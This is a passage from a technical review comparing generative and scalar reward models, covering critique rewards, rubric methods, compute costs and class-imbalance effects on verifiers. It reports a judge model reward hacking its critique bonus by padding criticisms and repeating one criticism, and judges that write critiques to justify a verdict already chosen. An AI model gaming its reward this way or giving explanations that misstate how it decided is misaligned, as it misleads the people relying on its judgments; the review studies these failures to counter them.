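The natural remedy is to reward the critique as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues extract the main points of the judge's critique and of the human critique, and compute their agreement S as an F1 score. This combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the judge made). The reward is

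$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the bonus for a good critique. The bonus also creates a training signal where there was none. If all eight assessments of a pair name the preferred response, a reward for the verdict alone gives them all the same value and GRPO learns nothing. With the bonus, it can still favour the assessments with better critiques.

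The judge learned two ways to earn the bonus without judging better. Both are reward hacking in the judge's own training, before any policy is trained against it. The team's first version measured agreement by recall alone, and the judge learned to pile up criticisms until some matched the human's. The team therefore switched to F1, which also accounts for precision. If the human made two points and the judge makes ten, including both, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.2, so the F1 score is 0.33 and earns no bonus. Late in longer training runs, the judge began to repeat the same criticism many times. Its outputs became very long and its critique reward rose, while its verdicts got worse. The team then prompted the language model that scored agreement to check for repeated arguments first.

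Human critiques are scarce. Of the 164,062 pairs in the team's training set, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had them. To test ways of training on such a mixture, the team randomly split HelpSteer3 in half and withheld the human critiques from one half. Giving the bonus on the half that kept its critiques and rewarding the verdict alone on the other worked worse than rewarding the verdict alone on both, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards. The team instead trained a second reward model, MetaRM, which takes a pair of responses and a critique and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. MetaRM supplied the bonus for pairs without human critiques. Its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed during training, so the team kept updating it on new critiques of the HelpSteer3 pairs.

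With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter judge did better on all seven test sets, and its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports a higher average, 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven results. The critiques became more specific, with more words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" and fewer such as "comprehensive" and "clear". In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised responses using only the judge's critiques. The revised programs solved 87.2% of a set of coding problems, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a judge trained on verdicts alone. Gemini may have fixed some errors that no critique mentioned, but it did the editing in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the critiques.

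Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two rewards. The reward for the verdict is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the reward for the list is its average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the annotator's come earlier. If the annotator gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Dividing the sum by the annotator's four reasons gives a reward of (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches came first and second, it would be 0.5.

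A correct verdict earns no reward, just like a wrong one, if none of its reasons match the annotator's. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but it also withholds reward when the judge gives a valid reason that the annotator overlooked. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 37.2%, compared with 21.1% for training on verdicts alone. On creative writing it rose only from 23.9% before training to 25.3%, so the judge had learned more about the kinds of reasons in its training data than about giving reasons in general.

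### Rubrics instead of a single score

Both methods reduce a human critique to one number, which tells the judge that its critique was poor but not what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail. They train a rubric generator, which reads a prompt and two responses and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. It first learns from rubrics that a larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted from human critiques. A second model then marks whether the judge's critique matches each point, misses it or gets it wrong. For m matches, u missing points and e errors, the critique's score is

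$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With two matches, one missing point and one error, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge had left out the point it got wrong, q would be 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. As in the earlier method, the judge receives 1 + λq for a correct verdict and no credit for its critique when the verdict is wrong.

The formula counts only points in the rubric, so extra criticisms carry no penalty, even when they are false. A judge could pile up criticisms again, as it did when the reward depended on recall. Li and colleagues report that their judge's assessments were about as long as those of judges trained in other ways, which suggests that this didn't happen in their single pass through the data.

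EnGRICH also uses the rubric when every assessment of a pair picks the wrong response. All the rewards are then zero, so GRPO gets no training signal. EnGRICH selects one assessment at random, shows the judge the rubric and the marks for each point, and asks for a revision. The prompt doesn't reveal which response people preferred or that the verdict was wrong. If the revision picks the preferred response, it replaces the original. In a group of eight, it then gets a training weight of at least +0.875, and the others get −0.125 or lower. But EnGRICH doesn't require a better critique. A revision that only flips the verdict gets the same base reward of 1 as one that also corrects the critique, so lucky guesses can still enter training.

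The rubric generator continues to train alongside the judge. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the judge's critiques the same way the human-derived rubric does. On the other pairs, it gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. After training, the judge works without a rubric.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the same two base models and seven test sets. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques.

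| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency × verdict | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Agreement bonus with MetaRM | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither of the two earlier methods beat rewarding the verdict alone by as much as half a point here, despite the clear gains reported for both in their original experiments. The comparison is uneven for rationale consistency, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. MetaRM used all 60,000 pairs, so its result is harder to dismiss, though it may depend on the base model or on details that Li and colleagues set differently. This comparison doesn't independently replicate their own method, and some of that method's advantage may come from the larger model that wrote its first rubrics.

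They also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using the Gemma model. The accuracies below are averages over the seven test sets. GPT-5.5 compares each critique with the main points of the human critique, and a critique counts as unreliable if it agrees too little with them.

| Version | Accuracy | Right verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No revision of failed assessments | 69.3% | 19.9% |
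| No reward for the critique | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Critique supervision only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator fixed after its first training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Continued training of the rubric generator is essential. Without it, accuracy falls slightly below the 67.4% of a judge trained on verdicts alone. Critique supervision on only a fifth of the data also doesn't improve accuracy, which is consistent with what Wang, Wang and colleagues found when they tried and failed to mix the two kinds of reward. In both cases the critiques still become more reliable, so better critiques don't necessarily make verdicts more accurate.

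It is uncertain how good the critiques are in absolute terms. If 83% of correct verdicts come with a critique that scores above 0.5 for agreement with the human one, the average agreement should be above 0.41. But the full method averages only 0.19 on a stricter measure that matches individual reasons. That average covers only pairs that every compared judge got right, but this restriction is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Comparing methods on the same measure is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

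### Whether the verdict depends on the critique

A sound critique followed by a correct verdict can still mislead a reader about how the judge decided. The judge can base its verdict on the two responses directly as well as on the critique, so it may have favoured one response from the start and then written a critique to fit.

After training on verdicts alone, the judge gave more one-sided praise. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that it often picks a winner first and then praises it. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own written reasons. Training therefore has to reward both the critique and the verdict to keep them consistent.

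Results from models with a scalar head indicate that critiques affect scores. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models that read a critique by another model along with the response. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench was 54.5% without critiques. It rose to 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo and fell to 43.1% with critiques by the much weaker Llama 2 7B. If the model had ignored the critiques, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. A stronger base model, with 35 billion parameters, depended on them less, and its accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 78.7% for the critiques tested. CLoud also lost accuracy when its head had trained on another model's critiques, which suggests that its scores depend on critiques too.

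In these experiments, however, the critique came from a different model or fed into a separate head, so they don't establish whether the verdict depends on the critique when a judge writes both as one continuous text. A more direct test is to edit the critique and have the same judge continue from it to a verdict. In the critique of response C, a developer could replace the statement that 17 × 4 is 68 with a statement that 58 is correct, remove the conclusion, and see whether the probability of "Yes" rises. If it hardly changes, the verdict doesn't depend on that step. The judge may have recognised the error directly from the response, in which case the verdict is right but the critique doesn't explain how the judge reached it.

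A quicker check is to have the verifier give a verdict both before and after it writes the critique. If the two verdicts nearly always agree across many responses, the critique probably adds little accuracy, and sampling more critiques won't help much. If they often differ, the developer can use labelled responses to check whether the critique corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

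## Accuracy and cost of generative verifiers against scalar reward models

Even when a critique improves the verdict, each token of it takes computation that could instead be used to sample more responses or run a larger scalar model. A fair comparison therefore has to account for computation as well as accuracy.

### What GenRM's headline figures compare

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that best-of-N with their critique-writing verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on two word-manipulation tasks, and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The lower figures are the solution-writing model's accuracy with one attempt and no verifier, so the gains include the benefit of choosing among many solutions, which a scalar verifier also provides.

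Results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, separate the two effects. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

| Subject | Accuracy with one attempt | Points gained by best-of-N with the scalar verifier | Further points gained with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 22.6 | 1.3 |
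| College mathematics | 47.6% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 12.1 | 3.5 |

In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier achieves 12.1 points of the full 15.6-point gain. Critiques add more in the two hardest subjects, but MMLU has only 100 test questions in each, so the difference is three or four questions.

The version of GenRM that answers "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the advantage comes with the critiques. But the critique version also had more to learn from. For the maths problems, it trained on critiques written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma verifiers, while the scalar verifier trained only on correctness labels. On the word tasks, the critique version performed almost as well as a perfect verifier, but it trained on error-free critiques written by a program, and few real tasks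 offer such good training data.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the critique-writing verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. However, it averaged 32 critiques for each solution, so it wrote 160 critiques to avoid generating 27 solutions. Fewer critiques might have been enough, since a single critique per solution beat the scalar verifier on college mathematics.

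### A worked example of the cost

Suppose the policy and both reward models each have 8 billion parameters, a prompt has 100 tokens, and a response has 400. Reading or generating one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, or 16 billion in total.

The scalar model uses about 8 × 10¹² FLOPs to process 500 tokens and return a number. If the generative verifier takes the same 500 tokens and generates eight critiques of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 8,500 tokens, or 17 times as many.

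Writing the response takes another 400 tokens, so each candidate takes 900 tokens with the scalar model and 8,900 with the generative verifier. With the tokens needed to sample and critique 16 candidates, a developer could sample and score 158 with the scalar model.

The difference in time can be even larger, because a network can process 500 tokens in parallel but has to generate a critique one token at a time. It can generate the eight critiques in parallel if the hardware has the capacity, but each still takes 1,000 sequential steps.

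### Equal budgets on competition mathematics

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared generative and scalar verifiers at equal total compute, counting both generating and checking solutions. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated up to 128 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition. The generative verifier, Heimdall, starts from the same 32-billion-parameter model and generates a long chain of reasoning about each solution. The scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and the team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

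| Task | FLOPs | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Score them with the scalar verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Check each one twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem. The scalar verifier did poorly when it was used to pick the highest-scoring solution. The standard method without a verifier is self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

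| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The last two methods combine scores with agreement. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer. Pessimistic verification takes their average score and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

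$$\text{value}(a) = \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here r̄_a is the average score of the n_a solutions with answer a, N is the total number of solutions, and the team set α to 0.5. Suppose six of eight solutions to "What is 17 × 24?" give 408 with a score of 0.7 each, one gives 398 with a score of 0.95, and one gives 418 with a score of 0.2. Picking the highest-scoring solution selects 398. The weighted vote gives 4.2 to 408 and 0.95 to 398, and pessimistic verification gives them 0.55 and 0.43 respectively, so both methods select 408. The weighted vote can also overturn a majority: if five solutions with the same wrong answer score 0.3 each and three right ones score 0.8 each, the right answer wins by 2.4 to 1.5.

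Heimdall's results also used pessimistic verification, so both verifiers benefited from agreement among the solutions' answers. With two checks per solution, its best setting, Heimdall was less accurate than the scalar combination at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs or 22.5 minutes per problem, and more accurate above them. By the team's timings, 22.5 minutes is enough to generate about 30 solutions and score them with the scalar model, or to generate about seven and check each one twice with Heimdall. With only one check per solution, Heimdall never matched the scalar combination's accuracy, even with 128 solutions.

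The paper reports the scalar combination's largest advantage, 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. Heimdall can check only about two solutions at that budget, and a verifier can't help much if neither is right. At 15.7 minutes, it can check four, and the gap is 2.8 points.

One Heimdall check takes about 76 times the FLOPs of a scalar score, but much of that difference comes from model size, since Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters as the scalar model. A small generative verifier would use much less compute, though it would probably be less accurate. Because the two systems differ in size as well as method, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of writing a critique.

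The improvement over plain voting is also uncertain on AIME 2025 alone, where a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues report narrow margins of error, but these cover only the random choice of solutions, not the choice of problems. Both combinations beat plain voting on all four test sets, which is better evidence of an improvement. But both methods need answers that a program can match, so they don't work for essays or advice.

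### Agreement on reward-model benchmarks

For open-ended responses, most comparisons measure how often a reward model agrees with a reference judgment. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from real users' prompts in 49 scenarios, with over 18,000 pairs of responses. It also has a best-of-N test, which a reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every other response in a list. The overall score averages pairwise and best-of-N accuracy for helpfulness and harmlessness.

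| Reward model | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 0.738 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | Prompted judge | 0.723 |
| Starling, 34 billion | Scalar | 0.712 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1), 8 billion | Scalar | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Prompted judge | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Prompted judge | 0.490 |

Zhou and colleagues see the ranking as a sign that generative judges have potential, but the leading judges are also among the largest models. Within the Llama 3.1 family, a trained scalar model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as a prompted judge with 70 billion, and far better than a prompted judge of its own size. However, the Llama judges were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained for this task.

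The labels may also favour some judges. GPT-4 graded the responses, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, came first. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on only 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, so a judge that leads by two or three points may not agree with people more often.

Trained generative reward models don't always outperform scalar ones. In the RLBFF experiments, the generative model was better than its scalar counterpart at judging correctness but worse at judging whether responses followed stated principles.

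### Training a policy on generative rewards

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues tested how the choice of reward model affects the policy. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with different reward models and no answer key. The generative judges reasoned in writing before scoring each solution 1 or 0. The table shows each trained policy's average accuracy on five maths competitions.

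| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2% |
| Athene | Scalar | 8 billion | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | Scalar | 8 billion | 36.0% |
| AceMath | Scalar | 7 billion | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Prompted judge | 8 billion | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 | Prompted judge | 1.7 billion | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | Prompted judge | 32 billion | 41.9% |
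| GPT-OSS | Prompted judge | 120 billion | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 | Trained judge | 32 billion | 43.4% |

The best generative judge led the best scalar model by 7.3 points, but it was more than four times as large. The two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced almost equally good policies. Size can't fully explain the lead, though, because the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat all three scalar models. Qwen3 was trained extensively in mathematical reasoning, and a judge that generates text can use that training directly.

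The judges and scalar models also differ in training data. The best judge learned from 18,774 of the policy's own solutions, which GPT-OSS had marked correct or incorrect, whereas the team used existing scalar models without adapting them to this policy. Training a scalar head on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same labels would show how much the judge's generated text contributes.

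A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the policy's solutions from 70% to 81%, but the policy gained only 1.5 points, 1.3 of which came from a single competition. When the judge was instead trained on other models' solutions, it improved on its own validation data, but the policies trained with it scored 40.4% and 41.1%, below the 41.9% reached using the judge without training. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that even an accurate judge gives no training signal on a problem if the policy's solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

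They also trained the policy on 1,000 user prompts without checkable answers, using the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the judge. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on two parts of Arena Hard.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Athene, scalar | 38.0% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
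| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 43.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Judge, one response at a time | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Judge, every pair | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

When the judge scored responses one at a time, as a scalar model does, its policy did worse than Skywork's on the first two tests. The policy did best overall when the judge compared every pair, so much of the judge's advantage here comes from joint comparison. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 written judgments for a prompt with eight responses, while a scalar model needs only eight scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners, so the win rates measure agreement with other language models, not with people.

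### Critiques of each step against an answer key

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first gives only a final verdict on the solution, like GenRM without critiques. The other two are process reward models. One marks each step correct or incorrect before its verdict, and the other also writes a critique of each step.

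Labeling the training data did not require an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked each solution 16 times, and the team labeled each step with the majority judgment. On 788 steps that the team also labeled by hand, the majority labels matched the hand labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

They then used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, and compared the judges with a reward that checks the final answer against a key. ProcessBench tests whether a judge finds the first wrong step in a solution. The last two columns give the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

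| Reward | ProcessBench score | Policy, one attempt | Policy, average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer key | – | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Step verdicts without critiques | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Step verdicts with critiques | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The critique-writing judge trained the best policy, although it scored lower on ProcessBench than the judge without critiques. On a narrower set of three benchmarks, the policy it trained reached 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for step verdicts alone and 33.5% for the verdict-only judge. Random rewards produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have worked.

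Rahman and colleagues suggest that written critiques provide richer feedback. But the policy in these runs received only a 1 or a 0 for each solution, based on the final verdict, so the critiques could help only by changing that verdict. This may also explain the mismatch with ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can locate an error, not whether its final verdict is right.

The judge beat the answer key even though it makes mistakes. Unlike the key, it can reject a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, and it carries over knowledge from the much larger model that wrote its training critiques. The experiment therefore doesn't show that critiques would beat an answer key without a stronger model's help. It does rule out base-model size as an explanation for the difference between the three judges, but the critique-writing judge still had richer training data and used more computation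 for each verdict.

### When each kind is the better choice

A scalar model is usually the better choice when responses are short and take little compute to sample and the budget is limited. If the responses end in a short answer, the developer should combine the scores with a vote, since picking the highest-scoring response did worse than plain voting on three of Montgomery and colleagues' four test sets. A scalar model also suits a developer who has many labels for the task but no strong model to act as a judge, as the Llama results on RMB suggest.

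Critiques become more attractive when further sampling brings little improvement or when each response takes a lot of compute. If an agent's attempt at a task is 200,000 tokens long, generating it and scoring it with a model of the same size means processing 400,000 tokens. Eight critiques of 1,000 tokens each add only 2% to that, and critiques ten times as long would add 20%. In the earlier example with 400-token responses, critiques increased the processing per candidate almost tenfold.

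For training policies on reasoning problems, the evidence favours a generative judge if its base model reasons well. This takes a lot of compute because the judge has to assess every response. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step for up to 1,000 steps, which is up to 256,000 responses, or 256 million tokens if each gets one 1,000-token critique. A generative judge can also use an answer key when a program can't, for example when the answer is an equation with many equivalent forms. On problems with such answers, a policy trained with a generative judge that compared responses with the key reached 43.2% on the five competitions, compared with 35.7% for a policy trained with a rule-based checker.

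A developer can also use a scalar model and a generative verifier together. In the earlier example, scoring 100 candidates with the scalar model and writing eight critiques for each of the top five takes about 130,000 tokens, less than the 142,400 for 16 candidates with critiques. This works only if the scalar model usually ranks a good response among its top five, which the developer can check on labelled prompts before generating any critiques.

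## How the share and difficulty of incorrect examples change a reward model

Scalar and generative judges both learn from a mixture of correct and incorrect responses. A developer can change the share of incorrect responses and how hard the errors in them are to spot. Changing the share mostly moves all the scores up or down together, while changing the difficulty affects which mistakes the model learns to recognise.

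### How class balance moves the scores

If a binary model fits its training data well, the log-odds of a yes have two parts. With u standing for a prompt and response together,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid u)}{P(\text{no}\mid u)} = \log\frac{P(u\mid \text{yes})}{P(u\mid \text{no})} + \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

The first part depends on how typical the response is of each class, and the second part depends only on the classes' shares. With equal classes, the second part is zero. With 75% negatives, it is log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, so the log-odds of every response fall by 1.10. The odds of a response that scored 0.60 fall from 1.5 to 0.5, which lowers its score to 0.33. A score of 0.90 falls to 0.75.

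As with the model trained on heart reactions, the order of the responses stays the same, but thresholds need adjusting. A system that accepts responses above 0.5 now rejects the response that used to score 0.60. The developer can correct for the shift by adding 1.10 to every log-odds or by lowering the threshold to 0.25.

All this assumes that the added negatives are of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose a developer has 100 correct solutions and 100 fluent wrong ones like response C, which gives 17 × 24 as 398. The developer then adds 200 empty replies like response D, which only promises to think. Negatives again make up 75% of the data, but the balance between correct solutions and incorrect ones that look like C hasn't changed. A well-fitted model therefore learns to reject D but scores C as before. To stop the model from scoring plausible mistakes too highly, the developer needs to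 add more of them to the data.

### Verifiers that answer "False" to everything

When an imbalance between correct and incorrect examples shifts all log-odds equally, the shift is easy to correct, but under reinforcement learning the same imbalance can make a verifier useless. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to write a critique of a maths solution and end with "True" or "False", and rewarded verdicts that matched the solution's correctness. When about 75% of the solutions were incorrect, the verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" every time. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions solved the problem. The evidence for the collapse is a single training curve, but the result is plausible because always answering "False" would earn the reward on about 75% of the solutions.

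Suppose 75% of solutions are incorrect and the verifier can't yet tell which. If it always answers "False", it is right 75% of the time. If it answers "False" for a random 75% of solutions, it is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The reward favours answering "False" every time. Binary cross-entropy would instead lead the model to predict a probability of 0.25 that each solution is correct, which can still move up or down as the model learns. GRPO can make the verifier permanently answer "False", because it gets no training signal from a solution whose sampled critiques all end in "False".

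Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, report a similar collapse in a model that learns to solve maths problems and check answers without an answer key. CoVerRL treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct and its rarest other answer as incorrect, and trains the model on equal numbers of checks of the two kinds of answer. In a comparison method without this balance, the model came to reject nearly every answer it checked, right or wrong, and the accuracy of its final answers fell from about 45% to nearly zero. That method also used a different RL algorithm, PPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

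Their analysis of GRPO gives a reason to expect that balance matters. Let p be the probability that the verifier calls a given answer correct. On average, GRPO pushes the log-odds of that verdict by

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

upwards if the label is "correct" and downwards if it is "incorrect". Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, so that both pushes have a size of 0.4. With equal numbers, the pushes cancel for any change that makes the verifier more lenient or stricter towards all answers. Only changes that separate correct answers from incorrect ones remain, much as with a pairwise loss. With three incorrect answers to every correct one, the total is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, a push towards rejecting everything.

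The same formula gives more weight to whichever class is harder for the verifier, which Pan and colleagues describe as an automatic curriculum. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers but also 50% of incorrect ones, the push is 0.22 for correct answers and 0.50 for incorrect ones. This works only for answers the verifier sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. If it accepts an incorrect answer 99% of the time, the push against that answer is only 0.10.

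Even with balanced training, one verifier missed many errors. It rejected about 22% of incorrect majority answers early in training and nearly 50% later, while discarding about 5% of correct ones. It still accepted about half of the incorrect majority answers, partly because the training labels treat the majority answer as correct. The choice of incorrect example mattered less than the balance between correct and incorrect ones, since replacing the rarest wrong answer with a random one made little difference to the model's accuracy on most benchmarks.

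### Step-level judges that accept too much

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, tend to be trained on data with the opposite imbalance. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a public dataset of maths solutions with a label for each step, are correct. Only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, because a single wrong step makes a solution incorrect. Compared with balanced training, the larger share of correct steps raises every log-odds by 1.0, so a step that would have scored 0.40 scores 0.64.

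They then collected the error rates of five judges on PRMBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

| Judge | Type | Correct steps recognised | Incorrect steps recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | Scalar | 95% | 31% |
| ReasonEval-7B | Scalar | 96% | 21% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Generative | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative | 52% | 74% |

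Agrawal and colleagues conclude that process reward models over-credit incorrect steps, and attribute this to the imbalance together with the cross-entropy loss. Four of the five judges do this, and Qwen-PRM-7B accepts more than two-thirds of incorrect steps. But GenPRM-7B has the reverse problem, rejecting nearly half of the correct steps. The judges also differ in their training data and methods, so the table can't show how much of the over-crediting comes from imbalance.

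In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge of step-by-step reasoning about images on data in which most steps were correct. They gave extra weight in the loss to solutions with at least one incorrect step, so that the judge wouldn't learn to answer "Correct" regardless of the evidence.

### PRISM's comparisons between steps

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training method that replaces yes/no labels with comparisons. Each training pair has one correct step and one incorrect step that continue the same partial solution, so the classes are balanced. Its contrastive loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the scores of the two steps.

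The argument for comparisons starts from a case in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly identical step with a small arithmetic slip scores 0.80. Binary cross-entropy penalises the 0.80 heavily and pushes it towards 0, which may lower the scores of the sound reasoning that both steps share. The contrastive loss only widens the gap between the two scores. That suits a search that chooses between continuations of the same partial solution, but, like any pairwise loss, the contrastive loss doesn't set a threshold for accepting single steps.

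PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. The team raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels by using later steps of a solution as hard negatives, because these steps are relevant to the problem but come too early. Training started with pairs that the reward model already separated by a wide margin, then moved to closer ones. The team discarded pairs in which the incorrect step scored higher because they are hard to learn from reliably, though they are also the clearest cases of over-crediting. The final training set had 132,000 pairs.

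The next table shows the results on PRMBench for models that all start from Qwen-PRM-7B. The last column is the benchmark's overall score.

| Further training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| The same, with curriculum | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
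| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

PRISM accepts far fewer incorrect steps, but it rejects three times as many correct ones. The curriculum contributed little in the smaller experiment. The choice of loss mattered more. In a matched test on identical positive and negative steps, the model trained with the pointwise loss accepted 67.3% of incorrect steps, compared with 61.8% for the pairwise loss. Both had the same class balance, so balance alone can't explain the improvement. The paper doesn't report how many correct steps each model rejected in this test, so the improvement may partly come from the pairwise model being stricter on all steps.

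The same doubt applies to PRISM as a whole, because any judge can accept fewer incorrect steps by raising its threshold. As a rough check, if the scores of correct and incorrect steps follow two bell curves of equal width, the error rates imply that the curves' centres are about 1.2 standard deviations apart both before and after PRISM training. On that assumption, nearly all of the change is a shift in strictness. But real scores may not follow bell curves, and Agrawal and colleagues also compared the two models across a range of thresholds, where PRISM had the better trade-off. That comparison is better evidence of a real gain in discrimination than the fall from 69.3% to 47.1%.

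A theorem in the paper predicts that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at any fixed rate of recognising correct steps. It assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of all correct steps and lowers those of all incorrect steps by the same amount. But PRISM rejected more correct steps at an unchanged threshold, whereas under this assumption it would have rejected fewer.

PRISM's results are less favourable on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. The F1 score, which combines performance on solutions with and without errors, rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and barely changed on MATH. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, it fell to 64.8, from 66.1 and 66.7 respectively. The labels in the published table seem to be reversed relative to the text. If the true-positive column refers to solutions with errors, as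 the pattern suggests, PRISM found the error in 58.5% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of the correct ones, down from 85.5%.

PRISM may still accept so many incorrect steps partly because its loss compares probabilities rather than log-odds. A probability close to 1 hardly changes when its log-odds change. If a correct and an incorrect step both score 0.99, the gradient on the incorrect step's log-odds has a magnitude of 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.005. The magnitude would be 0.99 with binary cross-entropy and 0.5 with a contrastive loss on log-odds.

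### Whether a later step is always a wrong next step

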